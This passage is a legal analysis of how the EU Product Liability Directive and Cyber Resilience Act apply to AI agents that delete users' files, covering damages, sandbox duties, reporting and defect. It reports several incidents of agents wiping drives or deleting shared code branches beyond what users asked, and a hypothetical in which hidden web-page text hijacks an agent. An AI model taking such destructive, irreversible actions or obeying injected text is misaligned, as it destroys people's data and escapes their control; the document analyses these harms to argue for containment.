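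In the closest real parallel to the case of Marta's sister, Nick Davidov asked Anthropic's Cowork agent in early 2026 to organise his wife's desktop, and it deleted 15 years of her photos (Landymore, *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC*). The photos were not in the computer's trash, but Apple's support staff pointed Davidov to an iCloud feature that restored them. His wife could have claimed for the loss of private data even though he ran the agent. Since the photos were restored, she would probably have had no material loss unless the couple had already paid a recovery firm.

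In late 2025, Google's coding agent Antigravity wiped the D: drive of a photographer and graphic designer in Greece while clearing a project's temporary files. He could not recover the deleted files, but most of them already existed on another drive, according to The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025). The OECD's incident monitor entry, *Google Antigravity AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive* (2025), therefore overstates what he lost when it describes the data loss as irreversible. Article 6 would cover any private files he had not copied but not images he used in his work, and a photographer's drive may well contain both.

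A user's post on Google's developer forum, *CRITICAL BUG*, describes a similar deletion in July 2026. Antigravity erased the C: drive of a laptop that held research, code and family photos. The user first wrote that decades of personal files were unrecoverable, but later said that cloud copies had saved most of them. The user still had to reinstall the operating system and lost days of work. If a court accepted that the laptop was damaged, it could award the cost of repair and perhaps the income lost in the meantime. The claim would be much weaker if the court found that only data had been lost.

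The largest potential claim comes from another post on the same forum, *Antigravity Delete My C*, in which David_Alves reported that the agent had wiped two computers about two months apart. The first held photos, videos, software projects and the recovery phrases (lists of words that restore access) for cryptocurrency wallets containing 0.4 bitcoin and 3,200 XRP. If the wallets held only private savings, the recovery phrases were private data, and the value of the lost coins would be a material loss resulting from their destruction. A manufacturer would probably call this pure economic loss, but Article 6(2) supports the owner's claim because the loss follows from a type of damage the directive lists. The directive would not cover the second deletion, which destroyed a project that an investor was paying for. The user's account is the only evidence for either deletion.

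### An agent that controls a home

Physical damage fits Article 6 more easily. Suppose a family asks an agent to save energy while they are on holiday in January. The agent turns off the heating through a smart thermostat, a pipe freezes and bursts, and water ruins the floor, a piano and the ceiling of the flat below. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 incidents with autonomous machines that do not use generative AI, 43 of which caused real harm, but these machines are not AI agents in the sense used here.

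The family could claim for the floor and the piano, and the neighbour could claim for the ceiling if they own it personally. A hotel bill while the flat dries out would be a material loss resulting from the property damage. If the water also destroyed a camera that someone in the family used for work, they could claim for it only if they had also used it privately, such as on holidays. A housing company that owned the building could not claim for its own losses.

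If the water also ruined the thermostat, whether the family could claim for it would depend on who had supplied the agent. If the family had bought the agent separately, they could claim for the thermostat as ordinary property. If the thermostat's maker had built the agent into it, Article 6 would exclude the claim, because the thermostat would be either the defective product or a product damaged by its own component. A private backup cannot undo water damage, so a claim for it is likely to be worth far more than a claim for deleted photos.

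### Whether most reported damage falls outside the directive

The nine reported deletions offer only weak support for the claim that most agent damage reported so far falls outside the directive. Five destroyed only professional data (Replit, Grigorev's platform, PocketOS, the TV show and Baude's notes). In a sixth, Davidov's wife lost private data but recovered it for free. The other three, all involving Antigravity, might have led to compensation for part of the loss. These nine are a small selection of incidents that attracted attention, and one or two more could noticeably change the proportions.

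Many news reports lack the facts needed to classify a loss. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'I broke something'* that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Under Article 6, the loss of even one private folder could support a claim, but the loss of work files could not, regardless of their number.

Larger collections of reports also leave unclear how much of the harm the directive covers. Zhong and colleagues gathered 290 reports and examined the impact of the 207 that involved confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. In 42% of these, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on: 15% involved system files, 14% the user's other files and 13% secrets such as passwords. In the other 58%, the harm stayed within the project. Much of the code affected there was probably professional, which the directive excludes, but a hobbyist's code is private data. The researchers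 did not sort the files by private and professional use.

The recovery figures suggest that fewer claims would fail because of free backups than the famous cases imply. Of the reported incidents with a known outcome, 40% involved some permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair, and only 31% were easy to recover from. The famous cases may differ because newspapers favour stories in which a company loses everything and then gets it back, or because well-known victims get more help from their cloud providers.

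Incident reports probably understate how common private losses are. Of the 290 reports, 205 came from GitHub, a site where developers share code and report bugs. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) also draws its 547 confirmed failures from GitHub. A parent who loses a folder of photos is much less likely than a developer to file a bug report there. Kumar and colleagues drew the 487 records in their registry from a wider range of sources, but they warn that nobody can tell from public reports how often agents fail. They searched in English, so they may also have missed incidents that Europeans described in other languages.

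The proportion could also change as more people use agents outside software development. Coding agents mostly work on code, much of which companies own. An agent that tidies a family computer works mainly on private data, which the directive does cover.

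## What the Cyber Resilience Act requires of agent software

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to assess a product's security risks and to meet a list of general requirements in proportion to those risks. It does not explicitly require AI agents to run in a sandbox, and uses the word only for regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised test programmes. For an agent that reads web pages or email and can run commands, the Act's rules probably amount to a duty to limit the damage it can do, although the vendor can choose how. The case for such a duty is weaker where the agent simply makes a mistake. The agents within the Act's scope are mostly those that run on the user's side. The reporting duties already apply, and the Act's other requirements start on 11 December 2027.

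### The manufacturer's risk assessment

Article 13(2) of the Act requires the manufacturer to assess a product's cybersecurity risks and to use the result at every stage from planning to maintenance. Article 3(37) defines a cybersecurity risk as the potential for loss or disruption from an incident, measured by both the size of the loss or disruption and the likelihood of the incident. An unlikely incident can therefore be a serious risk if it would wipe a whole disk.

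Under Article 13(3), the assessment must cover the product's intended purpose, its reasonably foreseeable use and the conditions of use, such as "the assets to be protected". For Marta's agent, those assets include every file she can open, since the agent can open them too. Foreseeable use includes whatever is likely to result from ordinary human behaviour (Article 3(24)), so the vendor must also assess use that is less careful than its manual recommends. For example, people will leave an agent running unattended, and many of them have no backup.

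The manufacturer must also state in the assessment which of the security requirements in Annex I, Part I(2) apply to the product and how it has met them. If one does not apply, the manufacturer must include "a clear justification" in the technical documentation under Article 13(4). According to Recital 55, a requirement may be incompatible with the nature of a product, but the manufacturer should then address the remaining risk in another way, for example by limiting the product to trusted environments or informing users. A vendor could fairly write that a coding agent needs a command line, but that does not explain why its commands should have access to the whole disk.

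For most software, the manufacturer does this assessment itself, and no outsider checks it before launch. An authority can request the documents later (Article 13(22)), and a manufacturer would struggle to defend leaving prompt injection out of its assessment of a web-browsing agent.

### The requirements closest to containment

Annex I never mentions agents, so the right-hand column of this table applies its general wording to an agent with a command line.

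| Requirement in Annex I, Part I(2) | Possible meaning for the agent |
|---|---|
| (b) Secure default configuration, with a reset | The agent starts with narrow permissions, and the user can return to them after widening them |
| (d) Protection from unauthorised access | Outsiders cannot take control of the agent or obtain the passwords it holds |
| (f) Integrity of data, commands and settings | Text on a web page cannot make the agent alter files or its own settings |
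| (g) Data minimisation | An agent that sorts photos does not read the tax folder |
| (i) Limited harm to other devices and networks | A cap on requests stops a looping agent from flooding a server |
| (j) Limited attack surface | Tools, connectors and network access stay off until a task needs them |
| (k) Reduced impact of incidents | A sandbox, a working copy or recoverable deletion limits the loss |
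| (l) Logging, with an opt-out for the user | The software records commands and file changes |

Point (k) comes closest to requiring containment. It calls for "appropriate exploitation mitigation mechanisms and techniques", which take effect once an attack has got past the other defences. Agents need such measures against prompt injection because some injections will succeed.

Point (d), on unauthorised access, fits a hijacked agent better than one with too many permissions. Marta installed the agent and let it open her files, so its access was authorised in the ordinary sense, even if it was far too broad. The stranger who wrote the hidden text in version B had no such permission and gained access to her files through the agent.

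Point (i) protects only the availability of services that other devices or networks provide. It covers an agent that overloads a company's server, but probably not the loss of the sister's files, since the storage service kept working after the agent deleted them.

Investigators can use logs to find out whether a deletion began with a misread folder name or with text from a web page, though logs do not prevent the damage. An agent that can write anywhere on the disk can also erase its own log, so a log is useful only if it is stored where the agent cannot change or delete it.

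Point (a) requires products to reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", which is a problem for the whole industry because models are well known to be vulnerable to prompt injection. A very strict reading would keep every web-reading agent off the market. The definition in Article 3(41) allows a more workable reading, because it counts a vulnerability as exploitable only if an adversary could use it effectively "under practical operational conditions". If hidden text can do no worse than spoil a disposable copy of some files, the model still has the weakness, but an attacker gains little from it. On this reading, containment is one of the best ways for a vendor to show that its agent satisfies point (a). No decision has yet confirmed or rejected this reading.

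### The argument for a duty to contain agents

The argument has four premises:

1. Prompt injection is a foreseeable risk for an agent that reads text from strangers.
2. Isolation reduces the harm when an injection succeeds.
3. Vendors can obtain isolation software at a reasonable cost.
4. A product's default configuration must be secure enough for its risks.

If all four hold, the default settings of such an agent should isolate it.

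A vendor could hardly call prompt injection unforeseeable. Digital Watch's *New ETSI standard defines cybersecurity rules for AI systems* reports that ETSI, one of the official European standards bodies, recognises indirect prompt injection as a threat in its AI security standard, EN 304 223. Nannini and colleagues also point to a list of the top ten risks for agent applications from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. Recital 51 of the Act mentions attempts by third parties to alter an AI system's behaviour, but only in connection with high-risk systems.

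Isolation clearly reduces harm to files on the user's own computer. For online accounts, the same reasoning supports narrow credentials instead.

Isolation technology is already available. Annex III of the Act lists hypervisors and container runtimes, which run other software in separate environments, and ETSI's *prEN 304 635 V1.0.1* is a draft standard for them. A comment filed with ETSI on an earlier draft of its browser standard pointed out that browsers already enforce "isolation of untrusted third-party content". Marta's vendor would have particular trouble arguing that isolation was impractical, because it had built a sandbox and shipped it switched off.

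The fourth premise is the easiest for vendors to dispute. Part I(1) of Annex I requires "an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks", and a vendor could argue that it reached that level without a sandbox, say with a filter for injected text and a bin that keeps deleted files for 30 days. An authority would have to compare that design with a sandboxed one. Approval prompts alone would probably be inadequate, given how readily people click "yes", but recoverable deletion might well be enough for an agent that only handles local files.

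The rule on defaults also has a gap, because point (b) covers only how the manufacturer sets the options a product has. A vendor that ships an optional sandbox switched off has plainly chosen an insecure default, but a vendor that never built a sandbox has no such option to set. The case against the second vendor has to rest on the provisions on attack surface and the impact of incidents, and on the general duty in Part I(1). Those provisions should be enough, since otherwise a company could improve its legal position by leaving out a safety feature.

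The Act requires vendors to reduce the impact of incidents by some effective means, but it does not require a sandbox as such. Recital 8 describes the requirements as "objective-oriented and technology-neutral". The annex mentions encryption and authentication as examples, and the drafters could have added isolation. However, the lists are not exhaustive, so the omission of isolation does not excuse a vendor from this duty.

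### Attacks and the agent's own mistakes

Because the Act deals with cybersecurity, version B of Marta's case is much easier than version A. In version B, a stranger manipulated the agent's commands without her authorisation, and point (f) requires protection of commands and data against such manipulation.

In Version A there is no attacker, and the agent simply mistook folders with similar names for duplicates. Recital 50 supports reading the Act as not covering such errors, because it describes the Act as addressing cybersecurity risks "in a targeted manner" and leaves other safety risks to other laws. Article 11 applies the General Product Safety Regulation, (EU) 2023/988, to those other risks where no more specific product law applies. Several of the Act's requirements also make sense only if someone might attack the product, such as the one concerning its "attack surface".

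Other parts of the text suggest that the Act also covers harm caused without malice. A manufacturer that reports a severe incident must state whether it suspects "unlawful or malicious acts" (Article 14(4)(a)), which would be pointless if every incident were malicious. The Act uses the NIS2 directive's definition of an incident, which covers, among other things, any event that compromises the availability or integrity of data. An accidental deletion compromises both. Point (i) refers to harm "by the products themselves", and point (f) covers modifications "not authorised by the user" without specifying who or what makes them.

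Whether Marta authorised the deletion depends on how one reads her request. The vendor would argue that she told the agent to tidy up and that tidying includes deleting. She would reply that she agreed to lose duplicates, not the only copies of her photos, which seems the more natural reading. Even so, "manipulation", the other word in point (f), usually describes interference from outside.

Taken together, the definitions give a vendor good reason to include mistaken deletions in its risk assessment. But the individual requirements fit such deletions poorly, and an authority could reasonably decide either way on whether the Act covers them. The decision matters a great deal for a vendor that considers only attacks and relies on a list of approved websites, but little for one that chooses a sandbox where the agent works on a copy of the data.

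### Agents made for one business customer

Annex I allows a manufacturer and a business user to agree to depart from the secure default for a "tailor-made product". Recital 64 describes this as a product fitted to a particular purpose for a particular business user, where both sides have explicitly agreed to different terms.

An integrator that builds an agent for one bank's data centre could therefore agree with the bank to deliver it without a sandbox. A vendor could not use a clause in its business terms to remove the sandbox from a standard agent, since thousands of customers receive the same product. Marta runs a business, but she bought an ordinary bundle, so the exception does not affect her.

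The recital refers to deviating from the security requirements in general, but the annex applies the exception only to the default configuration and to the rule that security updates must be free. Since the annex prevails, the bank's agent could have a different default configuration but would still need a limited attack surface and some way of reducing the impact of an attack, both of which support containing it.

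### Duties of vendors, integrators and users

The main duties fall on manufacturers, and one agent can involve several manufacturers. Marta's vendor is the manufacturer of the agent. If the integrator sells the bundle under its own name, it is the manufacturer of the bundle and must assess the bundle as a whole. It could not rely on the vendor's assessment alone, because it gave the agent credentials to change and delete files on shared drives.

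If the integrator had resold the agent unchanged under the name of its non-EU vendor, it would have been an importer. Under Article 19, importers must check, among other things, that the manufacturer has assessed the product, prepared the technical documentation and applied the CE marking, by which the manufacturer declares that the product meets EU rules. Under Article 21, an importer or distributor that puts its own brand on an agent or substantially modifies it takes on the manufacturer's duties.

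Article 13(5) requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence so that third-party components do not compromise the product's security. Recital 34 suggests checking for a CE marking, reviewing the component's history of security updates, searching public vulnerability databases and running further tests. The connector in Marta's case has no CE marking because a volunteer maintains it outside the market. The integrator would have to rely on the other methods, and a sensible test would include documents with hidden instructions, since the connector passes documents to an agent. If a manufacturer finds a vulnerability in a component, it must tell the maintainer, fix the problem in its own product and share any fix it has developed (Article 13(6)).

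Under Annex II, a manufacturer whose product is intended for integration must also give the integrator the information it needs to comply. If an agent is safe only with its sandbox on, the manufacturer should say so in the integration instructions.

Manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period of at least five years, or for the expected time of use if that is shorter (Article 13(8)). Security updates must be free, with an exception for tailor-made products, and where applicable must install automatically unless the user opts out. Manufacturers must also provide them separately from new features where technically feasible. This is useful for agents, since a customer should not have to let the agent send email to get a sandbox fix. Manufacturers may limit security fixes to the latest version if customers can move to it without extra cost (Article 13(10)).

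Users have no product duties under the Act. Marta can turn off a sandbox or ignore an update without breaching the Act, and so can a business that runs an agent, although NIS2 may impose separate security duties on the business. But Article 22 treats anyone who substantially modifies an agent and then supplies it to others as a manufacturer. The vendor must warn users about foreseeable misuse that may lead to significant cybersecurity risks (Annex II, point 5). Running the agent on a family laptop with the sandbox off would be an obvious example.

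### Reporting attacks and incidents

Article 14 of the Act requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents that affect a product's security. They report through a single platform to a national computer security incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

| Report | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
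| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure is available | Within one month after the fuller notification |

Version B probably requires a report once the vendor has reliable evidence of what happened. A malicious actor used a weakness in the agent on Marta's computer without her permission, which fits the definition of an actively exploited vulnerability in Article 3(42). The vendor does not have to know who wrote the page. It would find it difficult to argue that a weakness shared by all models is not a vulnerability in its own product, because Article 3(40) defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" and does not require it to be unique to one product. A researcher's good-faith demonstration of the same attack would not trigger mandatory reporting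 (Recital 68).

Version A could be reportable only as a severe incident. Article 14(5) includes incidents that harm a product's ability to protect important data, which could be stretched to cover an agent that deletes such data. But Recital 68 describes an incident in the manufacturer's own development, production or maintenance, such as malicious code inserted into its update channel. A single mistaken deletion on one laptop is unlikely to qualify, though a faulty update that caused thousands of agents to delete files would be more likely to.

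The manufacturer must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to reduce the harm (Article 14(8)). Filing a report does not in itself increase the manufacturer's liability (Article 17(4)), but this rule does not stop the reported facts from being used against it in court.

### Which agents need an outside assessment

Most manufacturers can assess their own products. The Act imposes stricter procedures on "important" products, which Annex III divides into two classes. Manufacturers can assess their own class I products only if they fully apply suitable harmonised standards, common specifications or certification schemes. Class II products generally need assessment by an independent body or a certificate even then, although Article 32(5) lets makers of free and open-source products avoid this by publishing their technical documentation. A product's core functionality determines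 whether it is important, so containing an important product does not by itself subject a larger product to the stricter procedures (Article 7(1)).

Browsers are in class I, and the browser category expressly covers some agents. Its description in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392 includes "browsers with AI agent integration", as quoted in minutes in *Proposal for Foundational Structural Re-Alignment of EN 304-617* (2026) from the web standards body W3C. The regulation took effect on 21 December 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Resilience Act Commission clarifies important and critical product categories*.

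A browser with a built-in agent therefore belongs in class I. A desktop agent that opens web pages in an embedded browser probably does not, because browsing is not its core function, but its manufacturer must still consider the browser's security. *Durchführungsverordnung (EU) 2025/2392* (2025), the German version of the implementing regulation, gives the example of a messaging app with an embedded browser, whose manufacturer must show that the whole app meets the requirements.

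Class I also includes "smart home general purpose virtual assistants". An agent sold mainly to run a household's heating, lights and locks would probably belong there, but Marta's agent would not, even if it could also reach her thermostat through a connector.

Container runtimes and hypervisors are in class II, so a company that sells a container runtime for isolating agents usually needs an outside assessment, even though a company that sells an agent with no isolation can generally assess itself. The European Union's *Annex I Important Products with Digital Elements* (2025) lists software that manages privileged access, which could issue narrow credentials to agents, in class I. The stricter treatment makes sense because many other systems depend on these products. It also does not deter an agent vendor from including a container runtime, since the core-functionality test applies to the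 agent.

The AI Act adds a procedure for high-risk systems. Nannini and colleagues classify agents that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness as high-risk, for example. If such an agent also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act and meets its requirements, Article 12 of that act treats it as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, provided that its declaration of conformity demonstrates the required level of protection. The assessment normally follows the AI Act's procedure, with exceptions for some important and critical products.

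Article 12 does not cover the AI Act's separate requirements on accuracy and robustness. An applicant-screening agent that deletes the wrong files by mistake may therefore raise an issue under the AI Act even if it is well defended against attackers. Tidying a family laptop is not a high-risk use, so these requirements would not help Marta.

### The state of the standards

Much of the uncertainty about containment could disappear once harmonised standards turn the general requirements into specifications a company can test against. Once the Official Journal publishes a standard's reference, authorities must presume that a product following the standard meets the requirements it covers (Article 27(1)). Standards are voluntary, so a vendor can show compliance in other ways.

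The general standard on product properties under Annex I, Part I, which most agents need, is due last. CRA Guide, an online guide that draws on the Commission's published answers, gives its deadline as 30 October 2027, six weeks before the requirements begin to apply. The standards on specific product types and on vulnerability handling were originally due in 2026. In July, cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026) reported a proposal to move those deadlines back by two months.

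ETSI has made the most visible progress, sending final drafts of 17 product-specific standards to 41 member organisations over the summer, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI launches approval process supporting Cyber Resilience Act* (August 2026). SAPinsider expected the approval procedure to finish between mid-September and mid-November. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act implementation* timeline scheduled the first standardisation deliverable for the third quarter of 2026.

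The timetable for the general standards is less clear. According to Applus+ Laboratories' *CRA requirements standards mapping*, members have finished voting on EN 40000-1-1 and EN 40000-1-2, which set out principles for cyber resilience, and publication was due in November 2026. However, a catalogue entry for EN 40000-1-2, CEN's *Cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements* (2025), gives February 2027. The public consultation on the vulnerability-handling draft closed in March, according to the entry for CEN's *Cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements* (2026).

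At least one draft standard, the August version of ETSI's *Cyber Security (CYBER); CRA; Cybersecurity requirements for browsers* (2026), is relevant to both agents and isolation. It has a group of requirements coded "ISL", apparently short for isolation, which appear under integrity protection, non-interference and exploit mitigation, but not under secure default configuration. The draft also applies to browsers with integrated agents, because it takes its scope from the official description of browsers, as ETSI's *prEN 304 617 V1.0.0* explains. This gives some support to the view that isolation is a normal way to meet the Act's requirements, but less to a rule on default settings. Browsers have long separated websites from one another, but that does not settle how to separate an agent from its user's files.

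The AI Act's draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, comes closer to addressing the problem of command lines. Nannini and colleagues report that it explicitly identifies open-ended code execution as a risk. They also cite a warning from the Future Society, a policy non-profit, that the Act's technical standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". For example, OWASP's list of agent risks came out too late for the drafters of prEN 18282 to use.

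### Enforcement and fines

National market surveillance authorities enforce the Act. If an authority has good reason to think that an agent presents a significant cybersecurity risk, it must evaluate the agent (Article 54). If the agent does not comply, the authority must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. For downloaded software, a correction could simply be an update that turns the sandbox on. Authorities must also carry out coordinated checks of product categories, and may obtain products under a cover identity (Article 60).

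Under Article 57, authorities can act even against a compliant product if it presents a significant cybersecurity risk together with a risk to health or safety, fundamental rights, essential services or another public interest. A vendor that has followed every applicable standard could still have to change its agent.

Breaching the security requirements or Articles 13 and 14 can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above €600 million, so a vendor with €2 billion in turnover could be fined up to €50 million. Most breaches by importers and distributors carry a lower maximum of €10 million or 2%, and the maximum for misleading an authority is €5 million or 1%. Authorities must take the gravity of the breach and the size of the company into account. Micro and small enterprises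 cannot be fined for missing the 24-hour reporting deadline, and open-source stewards cannot be fined for any breach of the Act.

These are maximum amounts, and no authority has yet been able to enforce the security requirements. Consumer organisations will also be able to bring representative actions over breaches that harm consumers collectively (Article 65). A breach may also support an individual's claim for damages.

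### Whether AI attackers outpace the Act

Mayoral-Vilches (2026) argues in *Certifying Ghosts* that AI has made the Act's one-time conformity check obsolete. The paper covers AI agents that attack other products and expressly excludes prompt injection and the security of agents as products. The argument is still relevant because an agent on a laptop is one of the products such attackers can target.

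Under Article 32, a manufacturer assesses a product before putting it on the market. Mayoral-Vilches reads the Act as requiring a new assessment only after a substantial modification. This worked reasonably well while finding flaws took scarce human skill. Now an AI agent can search for them for around $100 per attempt, so a product that had no known exploitable vulnerability when it was certified may have one a week later, even if nobody has changed it. The paper cites an analysis of 3,549 vulnerabilities and their exploits, in which the median time to exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025. If attackers are that fast, repairs made "without delay", as the Act requires, may still come too late.

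Mayoral-Vilches proposes that a certificate should instead confirm that a defensive AI agent is continuously testing and protecting the product. In trials on two robots, this kind of protection cut an attacking agent's success rate from 79% to 14% on a humanoid and from 75% to 8% on a lawn mower. The protection combined an AI defender with conventional measures such as a firewall, so the figures do not measure the AI's contribution alone. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which develops tools of this kind and would benefit from a rule requiring them.

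The paper is right that the formal assessment happens at a fixed time, but it understates what the Act requires afterwards. During the support period, manufacturers must keep the risk assessment up to date, test the product regularly and repair vulnerabilities. If they have reason to believe that a product no longer meets the requirements, they must immediately correct it or, where appropriate, withdraw or recall it (Article 13(21)). A vendor that learns its filter can be defeated by a new injection technique cannot defend itself by saying that the filter worked on the day of the assessment.

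The Act also provides for some outside review as attack methods change. Under one of the procedures for important products, an independent body must follow changes in "the generally acknowledged state of the art" and decide whether they call for further investigation of a product it has approved. It must also periodically audit how the manufacturer handles vulnerabilities (Annex VIII, Part II). This procedure contradicts the paper's claim that only a change to the product can reopen the question of conformity. However, most desktop agents get no such independent review, because their vendors assess conformity themselves.

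The point about speed still holds. Regular tests and quick repairs do not help a user who is attacked before the vendor fixes the flaw, and the Act does not specify how often a vendor must test. Containment is useful here because, unlike a security update, it does not depend on someone having already discovered the injection technique. A read-only folder, for example, stays read-only whatever text the agent has just read.

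## When missing containment makes an agent defective

An agent without containment is defective under the Product Liability Directive only if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. No court has yet applied this test to an agent. There is a strong argument that an agent sold to ordinary people is defective if it has broad access and no protection against permanent loss. The argument is weaker for a coding tool sold to experts.

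### The safety people are entitled to expect

Under Article 7(1) of the European Union directive, a court considers what safety people are entitled to expect, not simply what they predict. Most people may by now predict that an AI agent will make mistakes, but they need not accept that one mistake will wipe their disk. Recital 30 bases the standard on what the public at large may expect rather than what the claimant expected, so Marta's trust in the agent does not raise it. The same standard applies to her sister, who never chose the agent.

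The recital describes the aim as protecting people's "health and property" and does not mention data, but this would be weak support for a vendor's argument that losing files is not a safety matter. Article 6 provides compensation for destroyed data, and that provision would have almost no effect if the destruction of data could never show a lack of safety.

Article 7(2) requires courts to consider all the circumstances and lists nine in particular. Several of them bear directly on containment.

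An agent's design includes the permissions it starts with and whether it deletes files permanently or moves them to a bin. Its presentation includes the instructions and, in practice, the advertising. The public can expect more protection from an agent advertised as a helper for the family computer than from one sold for use on disposable test machines.

**Foreseeable use** includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances". Recital 31 gives the example of a machine operator whose concentration lapses. Agent users will give vague instructions and approve requests without reading them, so a vendor has to design for both.

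Courts must consider the effect of a product's **ability to learn** or acquire new features after launch. Many agents run on a fixed model but keep notes from earlier tasks and act on them later. Nannini and colleagues count this memory as "adaptiveness" under the AI Act, and a court could well treat it as learning under the directive.

**Other products.** A vendor must allow for products that people can be expected to use with the agent. For example, a storage service may erase deleted files immediately while a laptop keeps them in a bin, and an agent that works with both should handle the difference. According to Recital 17, a product could also be defective if it relies on internet access and becomes unsafe when the connection drops. An agent whose safety check runs on a remote server should therefore stop when it cannot reach the server.

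If the manufacturer keeps control of an agent after launch, a court deciding whether the agent is defective considers the moment when that control ended. Control includes the ability to supply updates, so expectations of an agent's safety can rise for years after launch. *Product Risks Today* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, calls the result a de facto obligation to keep up with current safety standards. The directive imposes no duty to provide updates (Recital 51), but a vendor that provides none risks its agent falling below the standard.

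A product can be defective because of a security vulnerability, for example if it does not meet safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements (recital 32). For a downloaded agent, these requirements include the Cyber Resilience Act's rules on default settings and on reducing the impact of incidents.

It is unclear whether breaching one of these rules is enough by itself to make a product defective. Article 7(1) can be read that way, since it says a product is defective if it lacks the safety the law requires. But Article 7(2)(f) lists safety requirements as only one of several circumstances, and under Article 10 a breach creates a rebuttable presumption of defect. That presumption would serve little purpose if every breach were already a defect.

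Freshfields also distinguish rules about the product itself, such as accuracy and cybersecurity, from rules about the company's procedures, such as risk management and documentation. They doubt that breaching a procedural rule makes a product defective. On the same reasoning, an agent could be safe or defective whether or not its vendor completed the required paperwork, such as the risk assessment under the Cyber Resilience Act.

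### Higher expectations for riskier products

The Court of Justice's leading case on safety expectations, *Boston Scientific* (2015), concerned pacemakers and implanted defibrillators. The manufacturer had found that some devices might fail, and health insurers sued for the cost of replacing them, though nobody had shown that the devices replaced were faulty. According to passages quoted in Sanchez-Graells's *Don't skip a beat*, the Court held that patients could expect a particularly high level of safety because of the devices' function, the patients' vulnerability and the "abnormal potential for damage". All devices in the same series could therefore count as defective without proof of a fault in each one.

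In *Defective Products*, the lawyer West (2015) read the judgment as limited to products that vulnerable people use and that have an abnormally high potential for damage. Recital 30 of the new directive supports that reading because it introduces the rule on product series using the example of life-sustaining medical devices. On that reading, someone who lost holiday photos could not easily claim the same level of protection as a heart patient. An agent that controls the heating or door locks in a frail person's home is closer to the medical device example.

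Software claimants hardly need the rule on series, because if a vendor ships a version of its agent with no sandbox, every copy has the same design and proof about one copy applies to all of them. The judgment is more useful to them for linking expected safety to potential damage. An agent that can open one folder can do limited harm, but one with the customer's full permissions can destroy all the customer's digital property, so the public can reasonably expect stronger safeguards in the second agent. Sanchez-Graells objects that this reasoning raises manufacturers' costs, which buyers then pay. That concern is serious for implants that cost thousands of euros, but less so for software protections that a vendor builds once and copies for nothing.

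### Poor performance, wrong outputs and carelessness

An agent is not defective just because it sorts photos badly or stops halfway through a task, since recital 30 excludes fitness for use from the test for defectiveness.

A wrong output is harder to classify. A vendor could compare a mistaken deletion to the mistaken horseradish advice printed in a newspaper in *Krone*. The press release on the case, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021), explains that a defect depends on characteristics inherent to the product. The advice was a service that the newspaper merely carried, and it concerned a separate physical item, the horseradish. The comparison works fairly well for a chatbot that recommends a destructive command to someone who then types it in, but it works badly for an agent because the agent carries out the deletion itself and its permissions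 are part of its design.

One wrong deletion does not prove a defect. Every AI model makes some mistakes, and if courts treated each harmful one as a defect, vendors would be liable for all of them. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) predicts that proving a defect in complex, adaptive systems will raise difficulties of interpretation. Missing containment is more definite and so easier to prove. It may be impossible to say how often a model can acceptably confuse two folders, but an expert can quickly check whether the agent could erase the whole disk beyond recovery. A claimant therefore has a better case arguing that the design let an ordinary mistake cause a permanent loss.

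Negligence concerns the company's conduct, while a defect concerns the product, so a careless vendor can still ship a safe agent by luck.

American law ties defectiveness more closely to carelessness. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes a test under which a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk. The test derives from Judge Learned Hand's formula, under which a company is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm and L the size of the loss. Suppose a sandbox costs €2 per customer and prevents a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing €5,000. The expected loss is €5, so the vendor should have included the sandbox.

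Article 7 contains no such formula, but its reference to "all circumstances" allows for the same considerations. Germany's Federal Court of Justice took a similar approach under the old law in a 2009 case about airbags that inflated without a crash. The court considered which safety measures were technically possible at the time of sale and whether the manufacturer could reasonably have been expected to take them.

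### The argument that an uncontained agent is defective

A vendor knows before launch that its agent will sometimes go wrong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an internal log of agent misbehaviour. In one case, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a program's code). The user may have meant only local copies, but the agent deleted branches on the shared server. Marta's request to tidy her laptop was just as vague.

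Vendors also know how to limit the harm. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that effective sandboxing needs both file and network isolation, because an agent with only one could leak secrets or escape. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* tells developers to run agents in isolated computers, allow traffic only to approved addresses and protect credentials. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* reports that the company applies similar limits to its own staff and does not run its coding agent Codex with open-ended network access. A company that considers isolation necessary for its own work would struggle to argue that customers were not entitled to expect some equivalent.

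Recital 32 strengthens the argument by referring to a legitimate expectation that software should be designed to prevent hazardous behaviour. It states that a manufacturer should therefore remain liable if it designs a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" and that behaviour causes harm. A vendor that lets a model choose its own steps has clearly designed a product with that ability.

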